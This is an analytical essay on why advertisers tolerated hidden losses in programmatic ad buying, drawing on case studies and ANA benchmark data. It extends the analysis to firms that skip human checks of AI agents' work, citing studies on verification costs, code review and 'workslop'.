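When Procter & Gamble returned to YouTube, it advertised only on channels it had approved. People were again deciding where its ads could run, but they reviewed whole channels rather than single impressions. According to the fifth view, most advertisers did something similar, so claims that they tolerated the problems are overstated. They gave up control over single impressions, which had never been worth checking by hand, and took control of broader decisions by drawing up inclusion lists, hiring verification companies and negotiating contracts that gave them their own data. They also moved spending into private marketplaces, auctions in which publishers sell only to invited buyers.

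Supporting this view requires evidence that advertisers acted because of the losses and that their actions reduced those losses. Three large companies made well-publicised cuts in 2017, and the ANA has followed a changing group of volunteers since its 2023 study.

### JPMorgan Chase opens 12,000 websites

In early 2017 JPMorgan Chase's ads were running on about 400,000 websites a month. The bank began a review after a *New York Times* reporter pointed out a Chase ad on a site called "Hillary 4 Prison", as Torres describes in *A JP Morgan intern who had to click on 12,000 websites* (2017). It looked at 30 days of data and found that only 12,000 of the sites, or 3 percent, had led to any activity beyond an impression, according to WARC. An intern then opened each of those sites and flagged about 7,000 as unsuitable. The bank kept the other 5,000.

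In Torres's version, the intern had 30 days to do the job, which is less than a minute per site in normal working hours. At two minutes per site, the review would have taken 400 hours and cost $8,000 at $20 an hour. Opening the other 388,000 sites would have taken nearly another 13,000 hours, so the filter made the review practical. A large bank could have afforded this review at any time, so the cost of checking can't explain why it waited for a reporter to call.

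Kristin Lemkau, the bank's chief marketing officer, told the *Times* that its performance measures had not deteriorated, but added that it had "only been a few days". WARC reports that the cost of impressions and the visibility of the ads had also hardly changed.

A few days are enough to see a collapse, but not to tell whether the ads bring in customers, because few people choose a bank in any given week. Even the controlled experiments that Lewis and Rao analysed left the return on advertising very uncertain, and JPMorgan only compared its own results before and after the change.

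The bank had also chosen the sites by a measure close to the one it then used to judge the result. If 388,000 sites had produced no clicks in a month, dropping them could hardly reduce the number of clicks. Unless the bank also cut its budget, it could now spend more on sites with a record of clicks, so its results should have improved. They only held steady, perhaps because the bank had spent little on the dropped sites, or because the 7,000 sites that the intern rejected had supplied many of the clicks.

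Selecting sites by activity would also have removed many small, honest sites. At a typical click rate of 0.2 percent, a site that shows 100 ads to real people has an 82 percent chance of getting no clicks. A site whose bots clicked on ads would have passed the filter.

JPMorgan's test counts against the idea that an advertiser needs hundreds of thousands of sites. If good ad space had been scarce, JPMorgan should have paid more per impression after moving to 5,000 sites, but it apparently didn't.

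Six months later the bank was advertising on about 10,000 sites, according to Digiday's *After cutting back site list in March, JPMorgan Chase has doubled*. That was twice the 5,000 it had cut back to, but still only 2.5 percent of the original number. Ken Van Every of the bidding platform DataXu thought that publishers had probably asked the bank to add their sites. He also doubted that the second 5,000 added much reach, since the most popular sites were likely on the list already. If he was right, the increase doesn't show that 5,000 sites had been too few.

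In March 2017 the bank planned to return to YouTube within weeks with a "human-checked" list of 1,000 channels, according to Freeport Press (2017). Digiday's *‘It’s certainly never going to end’* reports that the bank instead stayed away for six months and came back with its own algorithm for grading channels.

### Procter & Gamble cuts $200 million

Procter & Gamble (P&G), then the world's biggest advertiser, cut its digital advertising by $200 million in 2017, Cavale (2018) reported for Reuters. That was about 8 percent of its digital spending. More than $100 million of the cut came between April and June. P&G's chief brand officer, Marc Pritchard, told AdExchanger (*Pritchard's Progress*, 2017) that the experiment of dropping the "long tail of websites" had worked. P&G had gone from thousands of sites to hundreds, with no visible harm to sales.

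The main evidence came from P&G's finance chief, Jon Moeller. In July 2017 he said that the company's growth rate had not fallen after the cut and concluded that the spending had been "largely ineffective", according to Fox Business' *P&G Cuts More Than $100 Million in 'Largely Ineffective' Digital Ads*. He blamed bots and ad placements that did not help the brands.

P&G's growth rate is too coarse a measure to show whether the ads it cut had been working. P&G sells about $16 billion worth of goods a quarter. If half of each extra sale is profit, ads that cost $100 million have to bring in $200 million of sales to break even, which is 1.2 percent of the quarter's total. Other factors were changing sales by similar amounts. In P&G's *PG Q4 2017 Earnings Call* (2017), Moeller said that growth in the company's markets had slowed from 4 percent to about 3 percent over the year, and that P&G had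 lowered the price of Gillette razors in the United States. P&G's own sales grew by a little over 2 percent in the quarter, excluding currency effects and acquisitions. If the ads were useful, keeping them might have raised growth to 3 percent, and nobody could have told from the reported figure. Some of the ads' effect on sales may also have come after the quarter in which P&G cut them.

Moeller had reason to present the cut as painless. The investor Nelson Peltz was demanding a seat on the board, and annual sales had fallen from almost $74 billion in 2013 to $65.1 billion, according to Spanier. On the same call Moeller described the halt in spending as temporary.

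P&G later put the money into television, audio and e-commerce advertising, so its total advertising costs fell only slightly, from $7.2 billion to $7.1 billion. Marketing Edge's *P&G cut digital spend by US$200 million in 2017* (2018), which draws on *Adweek*, reports that the change increased the company's reach by 10 percent. Pritchard gave a plausible reason: P&G had been showing its ads to too few people too often. But he was changing the sites, the audience and the medium at about the same time, so the gain can't be credited to the shorter site list.

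Much of P&G's cut had little to do with fake sites. The company reduced its spending at several big media companies by 20 to 50 percent after new data showed that people looked at an ad in a mobile newsfeed for an average of 1.7 seconds. Its experience is therefore weaker evidence about ads bought at auction on the open web than it would seem from the $200 million figure.

### Uber turns off two thirds of its ads

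Uber's case is better evidence, because the company counted what it was paying for. In 2017 it was spending almost $150 million a year on ads to attract new riders. Kevin Frisch, who ran this advertising, kept hearing from the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the ads were still appearing on the right-wing site Breitbart after Frisch had cancelled them there. Frisch shut off every ad network that might be responsible, about a tenth of the spending, and saw no drop in new riders. He went on to cut $100 million a year, and the number of app installs stayed about the same, according to Birmingham's *How Uber Learned It Had A Huge Ad Fraud Problem*.

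Installs that Uber had credited to ads fell, and installs without any ad rose to replace them. The two changes were nearly equal, according to Uber's court complaint, quoted in indi.ca's *How Uber Discovered That 80% of Its Ads Were Useless*.

Frisch gave the example of a battery-saving app that runs in the background on a person's phone. When the person starts typing "Uber" into the app store, the battery app fakes a click on an Uber ad. The person installs Uber and takes a ride, and the ad network claims its fee, say $20, for a customer who was coming anyway. Uber paid only after a new rider's first trip, so each fee was for a real customer. Paying for results instead of impressions didn't protect Uber, because it couldn't tell which results the ads had caused.

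Stable installs show that most of the ads added little, but they don't prove fraud. Honest ads for a famous company can also add little if the people who click on them would have searched for the app anyway. The evidence of fraud came from the logs. Frisch described apps with 1,000 monthly users that claimed credit for 20,000 installs, when he would have expected about two.

The result is also harder to interpret because Uber was losing riders to the "Delete Uber" boycott at the time. Some of them may later have reinstalled the app without seeing an ad, but it would be quite a coincidence if their return had matched the loss of paid installs so closely.

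Frisch told the story in a podcast years later, and the rest comes mostly from Uber's side of its lawsuits. Uber said it had paid its agency, Fetch, more than $82.5 million and had suffered at least $50 million in damages, according to The Express Tribune. AdExchanger's *Is Uber’s New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?* reports that Uber later withdrew that complaint and sued five ad networks. In a separate case, Uber won a default judgment against the ad company Phunware because Phunware had destroyed evidence, including logs of where it had placed the ads, according to Reed Smith (2021), Uber's law firm. Both sides denied wrongdoing in Phunware's *Settlement Agreement and Mutual General Release*. The judgment is therefore weak evidence of how much fraud there was.

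### A test with a control group

eBay's test of its search ads, the one that made the news in 2013, was better designed. Its consultants had calculated that each dollar spent on ads for searches for "eBay" brought in $12.28. Steve Tadelis, an economist at the company, suspected that these people would have come anyway. A price dispute with Bing gave him his chance, because eBay turned off its search ads there and the visitors arrived through free links. The finance department then let him stop all of eBay's Google ads in a third of the United States for about three months.

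When eBay stopped its search ads in part of the country, its marketing department expected sales there to fall by at least 5 percent. They hardly fell at all, and Tadelis estimated that eBay was losing about 63 cents of every dollar it spent on search ads, according to indi.ca. Unlike JPMorgan, P&G and Uber, eBay had a control group, because the ads continued in the rest of the country.

### Why they looked

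JPMorgan and Uber began their reviews after being embarrassed by an ad on a political site. Pritchard also gave "brand safety", the fear that an ad will appear beside offensive content, as the first reason for P&G's cut. The fact that these companies acted weakens the fifth view a little, but lost money was not what prompted at least two of them. An ad on the wrong site can have a chief executive on the phone within hours, while wasted money can go unnoticed in a log.

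Frisch's account also supports the view that the people in charge of the ads did not bear the loss. He said that a manager used to paying $40 for a real install who finds a source charging $5 will celebrate instead of investigating. Saving $100 million did not impress his colleagues much, and they wanted to know how to spend it on growth.

### The ANA's benchmark

Three famous companies can't show what advertisers usually did. The ANA's benchmark covers more of them, using TrueAdSpend, the share of spending that reaches impressions good enough to pass all of the ANA's tests. It was 36 percent in the 2023 study and 43.9 percent in the ANA's next benchmark, which covered 21 advertisers from April to September 2024. Since then the share has gone up and down:

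| Quarter | TrueAdSpend | Internet television's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 41% | 30.4% |
| Second, 2025 | 37.0% | 44.2% |
| Third, 2025 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 36.3% | About 40% |
| First, 2026 | 43.3% | 47.5% |
| Second, 2026 | 45.1% | 41.6% |

The latest figure is a record, as the ANA said, and is 1.2 percentage points higher than in 2024. Most of the improvement since 2023 had happened by 2024.

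Television probably explains part of the drop in the second quarter of 2025, because its ads are harder to measure. For web and mobile ads alone, TrueAdSpend was 46.6 percent in that quarter and 47.1 percent in the next, according to the ANA. But in early 2026 television's share rose again and TrueAdSpend rose too, so television's share can't explain every change.

A breakdown shows more clearly what advertisers had fixed. Of every $1,000 that entered a bidding platform, this much went to each purpose in the 2023 study and in the ANA's figures for the first quarter of 2026:

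| Where the money went | 2023 study | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction costs | $290 | $259 |
| Ads that were not viewable | $95 | $133 |
| Invalid traffic | $5 | $2 |
| Ads whose visibility nobody could measure | $150 | $162 |
| Made-for-advertising sites | $100 | $11 |
| Impressions that passed every test | $360 | $433 |

The amount advertisers spent well rose by $73. They freed $89 by leaving clickbait sites and $31 through lower fees, but lost about $50 of that to ads that people could not see or that nobody could measure. Their largest saving came from clickbait sites, a form of waste that a person can recognise by opening a web page.

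### How far the clickbait sites really fell

The ANA's most impressive result is that made-for-advertising sites fell from 15 percent of spending in 2023 to 0.39 percent in the third quarter of 2025. But the 15 percent is a share of all participants' combined spending, and the 0.39 percent is the median advertiser's share. Some advertisers spent far more than the median. In the second quarter of 2025, when the median was 0.8 percent, the 25 percent of advertisers with the highest shares included some that spent up to 28.7 percent on these sites, according to the ANA (2025).

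The fall is still much too large to be explained by how the averages were calculated. The ANA's breakdown of total spending, which doesn't use medians, puts the share at 0.5 percent for the third quarter of 2025. If all 21 contributing advertisers had equal budgets, one advertiser at 28.7 percent would have raised the second quarter's average to at least 1.4 percent, but the ANA reported 0.6. The worst cases were therefore probably small buyers. The share rose to 1.1 percent in early 2026, and the ANA (2026) links the rise to AI slop, so it isn't enough for advertisers to check their lists once.

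Advertisers did change how they bought. The median number of sites and apps fell from 53,799 in the first quarter of 2025 to 28,958 in the second and 26,372 in the third, which was still more than five times the length of JPMorgan's first list. By the third quarter, half of the participants had direct contracts with their suppliers, according to the ANA (2025). Private marketplaces took 81.6 percent of spending that quarter, but they may matter less than that share suggests. In early 2026 the better half of advertisers used them about as much as the worse half, at 61.1 and 62.2 percent.

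The lower half remains the best evidence against the fifth view. In the second quarter of 2026, only 31.1 percent of its spending reached good impressions, compared with 52.3 percent for the upper half. The lower-half advertisers had volunteered and obtained their data, yet they did worse than the average participant in 2023. This doesn't prove they were tolerating the loss, because many had only just joined and much of their shortfall was in ads that nobody could measure.

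### Kimberly-Clark's result

The ANA uses Kimberly-Clark, which makes Kleenex and Huggies, as its example of what an advertiser can do with the data. The company cut its TrueCPM, the price of a thousand good impressions, by 31.4 percent, so it got 45.7 percent more good impressions per dollar. If the price had started at $10 per thousand, $1 million would have bought 100 million good impressions before the cut and about 146 million after it, at $6.86 per thousand.

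Kimberly-Clark did this without paying more per ordinary impression, according to the ANA (2026). But the ANA also reported in the same announcement that, on identical television ad space, the share of ads counted as viewable could range from 0 to 100 percent depending on the measuring equipment. An advertiser could therefore improve its TrueCPM by switching to sellers with better equipment, even if no more people saw its ads. Some of Kimberly-Clark's gain may have come this way.

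The ANA has also published cases in which the cost per conversion (a sale or sign-up credited to an ad) fell by nearly 40 percent, and calls them "real-world proof" that better placements improve business results (ANA, 2026). Uber's fraudulent installs had looked cheap too, so proving this would require a control group.

### Who is in the benchmark

The participants are volunteers, and they can contribute only if their suppliers release the logs. Getting those logs, one of the main obstacles to measuring the loss, has become easier. In 2023, 21 of the 67 companies that wanted to join managed to (31 percent). That rose to 21 of 39 (54 percent) in the third quarter of 2025 and 66 of 86 (77 percent) in the first quarter of 2026. But the sample also tripled between those two quarters, so a change in TrueAdSpend may come from new members rather than better buying.

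The ANA's TrueAdSpend figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 are inconsistent. TrueAdSpend was 56.7 percent for the upper half of advertisers and 37.5 percent for the lower half, but 36.3 percent for the whole market. A weighted average of the two halves can't be lower than both, so the ANA must have calculated the market figure differently or from other data.

The definition of a good impression has also changed. In an undated glossary from Fiducia, the ANA's partner, the test doesn't include whether an ad ran on a made-for-advertising site, because Fiducia considers that label subjective. The test in the 2026 releases does. These sites now receive only about 1 percent of spending, so the change makes little difference, but in 2023 it could have moved the result by 10 points.

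Fiducia sells the data service that participants use, and the ANA recruits members for the benchmark in the same reports that announce its successes. Those reports can overstate the gains. In November 2025 the ANA announced $13.6 billion in efficiency gains, which it calculated by multiplying an 11-point improvement by a $123 billion market. The improvement applied only to web and mobile ads, but the market also included television, digital audio and outdoor screens. With television included, TrueAdSpend had risen by 3 points, which would reduce the gains to $3.7 billion. Even that figure assumes that every advertiser in the market improved as much as the 21 volunteers.

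### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can all account for an advertiser that does nothing. They differ in what should make it act.

| Explanation | The loss becomes visible | Checking gets cheaper | The decider bears the loss | Rivals move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking cost too much | Action only where the loss exceeds the cost. *Contradicted by JPMorgan's long wait* | Many more checks. *Partly supported* | Little change. *Doubtful* | Little change, unless rivals share their lists. *Untested* |
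| The loss could not be measured | Quick cuts. *Supported for clickbait sites* | More checks, if they reveal the loss. *Partly supported* | Little change, since the buyer still can't see the loss. *Doubtful* | Firms learn from a rival's results. *Weakly supported* |
| Those who could act did not bear the loss | Little change until someone senior takes an interest. *Supported by JPMorgan and Uber* | Little change. *Mixed* | Quick cuts. *Supported outside ad buying* | Managers follow if their bosses ask why they haven't. *Untested* |
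| Advertisers needed the reach | Little change. *Contradicted for clickbait sites* | Little change. *Untested* | Little change. *Untested* | Whoever moves first loses audience or pays more. *Contradicted by JPMorgan's and P&G's own reports* |
| The tolerance is overstated | Quick cuts and new controls. *Supported for clickbait sites* | More checks. *Partly supported* | Little change, since firms act already. *Doubtful* | Controls spread. *Supported among volunteers* |

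The clickbait sites are the clearest test of what happens when a loss becomes visible. The ANA publicised them in June 2023, and within two years its participants had nearly stopped buying on them. This fits the measurement view and the fifth view. It counts against the reach view, since advertisers gave up a fifth of their impressions without obvious harm. But available data did not help until someone with authority wanted to know what it showed. Uber had the incriminating logs all along, and most firms in Rao and Simonov's study kept buying ads on their own names after eBay's result made the news.

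Cheaper checking is harder to judge. More advertisers obtained their logs as access became easier, but JPMorgan's review would have been affordable years earlier.

No case in ad buying isolates the effect of making whoever decides bear the loss, though evidence from payment cards and affiliate programs suggests that it matters. P&G was making a change of this kind in 2017, when it raised the number of units whose results determine bonuses from 25 to more than 100, but it changed much else that year, so the effect of the bonuses can't be isolated.

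JPMorgan and P&G both acted before their rivals and reported no penalty. But one buyer's experience can't show what would happen to prices if every large advertiser wanted the same 5,000 sites.

### Observations that would settle the disputes

Better experiments could settle most of this and would not be very expensive. To test whether advertisers are unaware of their losses or put off by the work of checking, the ANA could give one random group a free report on the money they lose at each site. It could offer another group a free service that removes bad sites without telling them how much they were losing. If the report alone leads advertisers to cut bad sites, ignorance was the problem. If they ignore the report but accept the service, the work of checking put them off.

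Researchers could test whether incentives matter more than information by sending the same report to marketing managers at some companies and finance directors at others. If only the finance directors act, the marketing managers saw the loss but had no reason to care. A company with many brands could test this more directly by letting randomly chosen brand managers keep part of the money they save.

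An advertiser could test the reach view by restricting its ads to a few thousand sites in randomly chosen regions and counting the people it reaches, as eBay did with sales. Many advertisers would have to do this at once in the same regions to learn about prices.

Testing the fifth view requires records that follow the same advertisers over several years, include some that never volunteered, and show when each learned of its losses. The tolerance was overstated if most of them cut the waste within a year of finding out, but not if they are still buying the same share of bad placements three years later.

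## The case that firms will accept small hidden losses from AI agents

Advertisers lost money under five conditions: little money was at stake in each impression, there were too many impressions to review, results were hard to measure, the people making decisions often did not bear the loss, and advertisers were under pressure to keep up with rivals. A firm that hands work to an AI agent under the same conditions may well accept the agent's mistakes, as advertisers accepted bad placements.

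Answering customer messages is a similar case. Suppose an agent answers 50,000 messages a month for an online shop, and 3 percent of its answers contain a mistake that costs the shop $10, such as a refund it did not owe. The shop loses $15,000 a month, or 30 cents a message. Paying people $20 an hour to spend two minutes checking each answer would cost about $33,000 a month. If they caught half of the mistakes, the shop would save $7,500.

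The shop would also struggle to see the loss. Customers rarely complain about a refund they weren't owed. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may complain or may just buy elsewhere next time, and the monthly sales figures will look much the same.

Other work meets fewer of the conditions:

| Condition | Customer messages | Matching invoices to payments | Changes to software |
|---|---|---|---|
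| Small stakes per case | Usually | Only for small invoices | Usually, though some changes affect every customer |
| Too many cases to review | Yes, at a large firm | Partly, since staff can check the largest first | Increasingly |
| Results hard to measure | Yes | Less so, because the accounts have to balance | Partly, since crashes are obvious and poor design isn't |
| Whoever skips the check escapes the loss | Often, if the firm judges the support team on speed | Less often, since the finance department answers for errors | Often, since later developers inherit the problems |
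| Pressure to keep up with rivals | Strong | Weak | Strong |

Invoices are the best counterexample. If an agent pays the same $4,000 invoice twice, the firm's records will no longer match the supplier's, and someone will probably notice at the end of the month. But if the agent accepts a $12 overcharge, both sets of records will show the same wrong amount, so the firm can miss thousands of such overcharges.

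### Work gets cheaper faster than checks do

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect problems of this kind to spread throughout the economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work.) In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result can't fall nearly as fast, because it depends on human time and experience and on how long mistakes take to show up. A growing share of work therefore becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

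In the shop, a reply that takes a person ten minutes to write costs $3.33, and a colleague's two-minute check adds 67 cents, a sixth of the total. If an agent writes the reply for one cent, the check makes up more than 98 percent of the cost, so a manager looking for savings has almost nothing else to cut.

The cost of writing a reply doesn't affect whether it is worth checking. The check saves 15 cents and costs 67 whether the reply cost three dollars or one cent. Cheaper work does make new tasks worth doing, but only without a check. Suppose the shop could send each customer a personal follow-up message that brought in 50 cents in extra sales, and mistakes were as common and as costly as in its replies. At $3.33 a message, the shop would never have sent them. With an agent and no check, the shop earns 50 cents, spends 1 cent on the message and loses 30 cents to mistakes, which leaves a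 profit of 19 cents. With a check, it would lose 33 cents on every message.

Catalini and colleagues write that unverified use becomes "privately rational" in cases like this. The hidden losses grow if other people bear part of them. If each mistake also costs the customer $50, a 67-cent check prevents 90 cents of harm per message. The check is then worth doing for the shop and its customers together, but it still saves the shop only 15 cents. Catalini and colleagues call harm that firms pass on like this a "Trojan Horse" externality, and predict that measured output will rise while a hidden debt builds up.

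The paper presents the widening gap between what agents can do and what people can check as its first result, but the gap follows almost directly from the model's assumptions about costs. If the cost of automation falls exponentially and human time limits how far the cost of verification can fall, the gap between them has to grow. Whether verification really behaves like this is an empirical question that needs evidence from outside the model. Better tools could cut a two-minute check to ten seconds, and the paper itself urges firms to invest in them. The conclusion that firms will skip checks also requires assuming that a check costs a firm more than its own share of the loss the check would prevent.

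The paper also makes two less obvious claims. The first is that firms will run short of people who can check agents' work, because beginners become experts by doing the routine tasks that agents take over. The second is that experts speed up their own replacement when they turn what they know into training data. Both are plausible, but the first depends on beginners having no other way to learn, and the paper also predicts that AI will help people practise in simulations.

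Early users of AI seem to have been fairly careful about what they handed over to it. Catalini and colleagues note that the first popular systems produced chat, images and short code, which a person can check in seconds. They warn about the longer tasks that agents are now taking on.

### When a worker stops checking

An employee often decides how carefully to check an AI's work, and the employer sees only the result. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the output, or give it to an AI without checking. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand.

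The paper's default example uses arbitrary units:

- The worker succeeds at 75 percent of tasks and the AI at 65 percent.
- The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so the difference between them is worth 14. For the firm, the figures are 14 and 12, a difference of 26.
- The AI costs nothing to use. The cost of doing or redoing a task by hand varies with the worker's efficiency, and is 2.5 for a worker in the middle of the range.
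- Checking takes an effort s between 0 and 1, which costs the worker s.
- The firm bears 30 percent of whatever the work costs the worker, for example through pay.

The share of the AI's errors that the worker catches is

φ = 1 − 1 / (1 + 2αs)

where α is the worker's checking skill. At full effort, a worker with a skill of 0.5 catches half of the errors.

The worker first decides whether to use the AI. Handing over the task saves the worker 2.5 but lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, a loss of 1.4. The worker hands it over because the net gain is 1.1.

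Next comes the check. A caught error is worth 0.75 × 14 − 2.5 = 8 to the worker, because the second attempt succeeds three times in four and costs 2.5. The AI gets 35 percent of tasks wrong, and the first bit of effort catches errors at a rate of 2α. Checking therefore pays for the worker only if

2α × 0.35 × 8 > 1, or α > 0.18

For the firm, a caught error is worth 0.75 × 26 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 18.75, and a unit of checking effort costs only 0.3. Once the AI has done the task, the firm would want the worker to check if

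2α × 0.35 × 18.75 > 0.3, or α > 0.02

A worker whose skill is between 0.02 and 0.18 checks nothing, although the firm would want some checking. At a skill of 0.1, a worker making full effort would catch only one error in six, so even a diligent worker with an accurate view of the AI would reasonably choose not to check. The success rate falls from 75 to 65 percent, and the firm ends up 1.85 worse off than if the worker had done everything by hand.

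Smaller stakes make the problem worse. If the worker's gain and loss shrink tenfold, to 0.8 and 0.6, a caught error is worth 0.75 × 1.4 − 2.5 = −1.45. Finding a mistake then makes the worker worse off, because redoing the task takes more effort than success is worth, so even a perfect checker would check nothing. The paper's assumptions exclude a cut this deep, since the worker would have lost out by doing the task by hand even before AI arrived. A 40 percent cut is within those assumptions, and it raises the skill level at which checking begins from 0.18 to 0.38.

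These results assume that a small task takes as much effort to check and redo as a large one. If checking and redoing also took a tenth of the effort, the threshold would stay at 0.18. A $40 invoice takes about as long to check as a $4,000 one, so the results apply well to invoices. They apply less well to a two-line reply, which is much quicker to check than a contract.

Better AI can also increase the firm's losses. Suppose a fast worker can do a task by hand at a cost of 1 and succeeds 75 percent of the time, but is poor at checking the AI's work. If the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time, handing the task over saves 1 but adds 1.4 in failure costs, so the worker does it by hand. If the AI improves to 70 percent, the added failures cost only 0.7, so the worker hands everything over without checking. The firm's success rate then drops from 75 to 70 percent.

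In the model, some workers also make the firm better off by using AI. When doing the task by hand costs 2.5, these are the workers with a checking skill above about 0.37. A firm that can observe checking can also pay for it directly. Huang and colleagues give the example of a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, which would lower the worker's threshold from 0.18 to 0.14.

The paper uses one clinician reading chest X-rays to show how to fit the model to data, but it does not test these predictions. Working alone, the clinician fully matched expert diagnoses in 17 of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 14, and the clinician with the AI did so in 15, in about a third less time. Under the model's assumptions, the clinician caught only about 9 percent of the AI's errors. A difference of one or two cases is far too small to show how clinicians in general behave.

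### Twice the code, with less human review

Much better data exist for software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted code changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, more than double the 21.2 of early 2025.

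AI may not have caused all of this increase. The researchers compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI tools with how colleagues' output changed over the same months, and their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

A colleague normally reviewed a change before it went into the product. The company's total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

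| Share of changes | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI reviewer checked it | 19% | 84% |

Because the total also tripled, these shares imply that the number of changes no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The number that received a reviewer's comment rose by about two thirds, so people were doing more careful reviewing than before but still falling further behind. The company's official measure, accepted changes per engineer, reflected the faster output but not the fall in the share of changes reviewed, much as a low price per thousand impressions could hide bad placements from an advertiser.

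The usual signs of trouble did not appear. The share of submitted changes that the company accepted stayed roughly flat, and the revert rate (the share of changes that undo an earlier change, usually because it broke something) did too. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks.

Flat revert rates are good evidence that AI had not started breaking the product every week, but much weaker evidence about small faults. Before developers revert a change, somebody has to notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide that undoing it is easier than patching it. A discount rounded the wrong way for one customer in a thousand may never lead to a revert. Suppose 2 percent of changes contain an obvious fault and 5 percent a subtle one. If lighter review let the subtle faults double to 10 percent, the revert rate could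 stay at 2 percent. It could even fall, because fewer people would be reading the code and noticing problems.

The number of reverts can also grow when the revert rate does not. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all changes rose to 1.8 times. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they do not rule out hidden costs. Their study shows that a company that rewards output may let human review fall behind. It does not show that the company tolerated a loss in the sense used here, because nobody had found one.

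The company's spending also shows that automating work with AI does not always get cheaper over time. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly bill for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and its AI spending per change rose more than tenfold. The tools may still have saved money by saving developers' time.

### Mistakes that land on a colleague

Skipping a check is easier when somebody else has to deal with the mistake. Researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks polished but leaves the recipient to do the thinking. *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reports a survey of 1,150 full-time US employees, in which 53 percent admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality,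 and 41 percent could remember receiving such work. In a representative survey of 962 US desk workers, described in the preprint *Workslop*, the figures were 52.7 and 38 percent.

The best-known estimate of the cost of workslop is $186 per worker per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. It assumes that each incident takes almost two hours to sort out, according to The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside*. The $9 million total is correct only if the $186 applies just to the 41 percent of workers who receive workslop. AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* says an incident takes only about 20 minutes longer than it would have if the sender hadn't used AI. On that basis, AI is responsible for about $1.6 million of the $9 million. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out that employees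 were sending each other bad memos and slides long before AI.

Niederhoffer and colleagues blame managers more than employees. In their survey, 41 percent said that leaders had encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions, and overworked staff may respond by using it for show. BetterUp has an interest in this explanation, since it sells coaching and Robichaux is its chief executive. But the preprint also found that people sent more workslop when their organisation encouraged AI use and they had little say in how to use it. In one severe case of such pressure, cited by He and colleagues, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

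Most people seem to know they should check AI-generated work before passing it on. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked workers at Microsoft what counts as good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI. Of the roughly 990 whose answers they analysed, 63.6 percent said the sender should read and verify the work first. These workers were describing what they expect of others, which is easier than doing it themselves when busy. The surveys of workslop suggest that many people who would agree with this rule break it.

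Recipients can object only to workslop they notice, and they are less likely to notice it when they don't know that AI was involved. In a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, described in the University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, 61 percent had avoided revealing that they used AI and 55 percent had passed off its output as their own. A reader who thinks a colleague worked out the figures in a report may not look for the kind of mistake an AI makes.

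Even an alert reader could miss some losses. In *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a project lead at a software company describes an AI note-taker that left out tasks people had been given and turned passing remarks into new ones. Some colleagues paid less attention in meetings because they expected to get the notes afterwards, so fewer people could correct the notes. If the notes leave out a task, the person who was supposed to do it may never find out, and the team may blame the delay on something else. This is one person's account, but no survey of workslop would count such a loss, because nobody receives a document they recognise as bad.

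### Advertisers hand over more of the buying

The closest case comes from advertising itself, where buyers began handing decisions to AI soon after regaining some control over their placements. Google opened Performance Max to all advertisers in November 2021, and Meta introduced Advantage+ shopping campaigns in 2022. The advertiser supplies a budget, some pictures and text, and a goal, such as $4 of sales for each dollar spent. The platform's software chooses who sees the ads, where they appear, what to bid and which picture to show. A single Performance Max campaign can place ads in search results, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other companies' websites.

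The conditions from programmatic buying all hold here, and the buyer has fewer decisions left to review. What the buyer can still inspect depends on the platform:

| What the buyer may want to know | What the buyer can inspect |
|---|---|
| Total spending and sales | Both, but the platform decides which sales to credit to its ads |
| Which channels took the money | Performance Max at first did not show this, and Google added a report in 2025 |
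| Which outside sites carried the ads | Google has long provided a list with impressions, but without the cost of each site |
| What happened to each impression | Neither product provides log-level data |
| Whether the ads caused the sales | The buyer can test this by stopping the ads for some regions or people |

The review that would have paid off for a typical large advertiser started from a list of sites and what the advertiser had spent on each. A buyer who sees impressions but not costs for each site can still open the sites and exclude the bad ones, but can't easily tell how much it spent on them.

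The platform's measure of success can also be misleading. Suppose a campaign costs $100,000 and the platform credits it with $400,000 of sales, exactly the target. If a quarter of those sales came from people who had searched for the company by name and would have bought anyway, the ads brought in only $300,000. Advertising to such customers is the easiest way for the software to reach the target. eBay discovered the same problem with its search ads. Google now lets Performance Max advertisers exclude searches for their own brand, but they have to know about the problem to use the setting.

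The popularity of these products shows that many advertisers will accept less information in return for less work and a good reported result. But a buyer who has never measured the hidden loss isn't knowingly accepting it, and the software may also find customers that a person would have missed. Handing over the decisions may be an improvement for a small shop, which could never have paid someone to review thousands of sites. A large advertiser that could measure the loss with a regional test has less excuse for not doing so.

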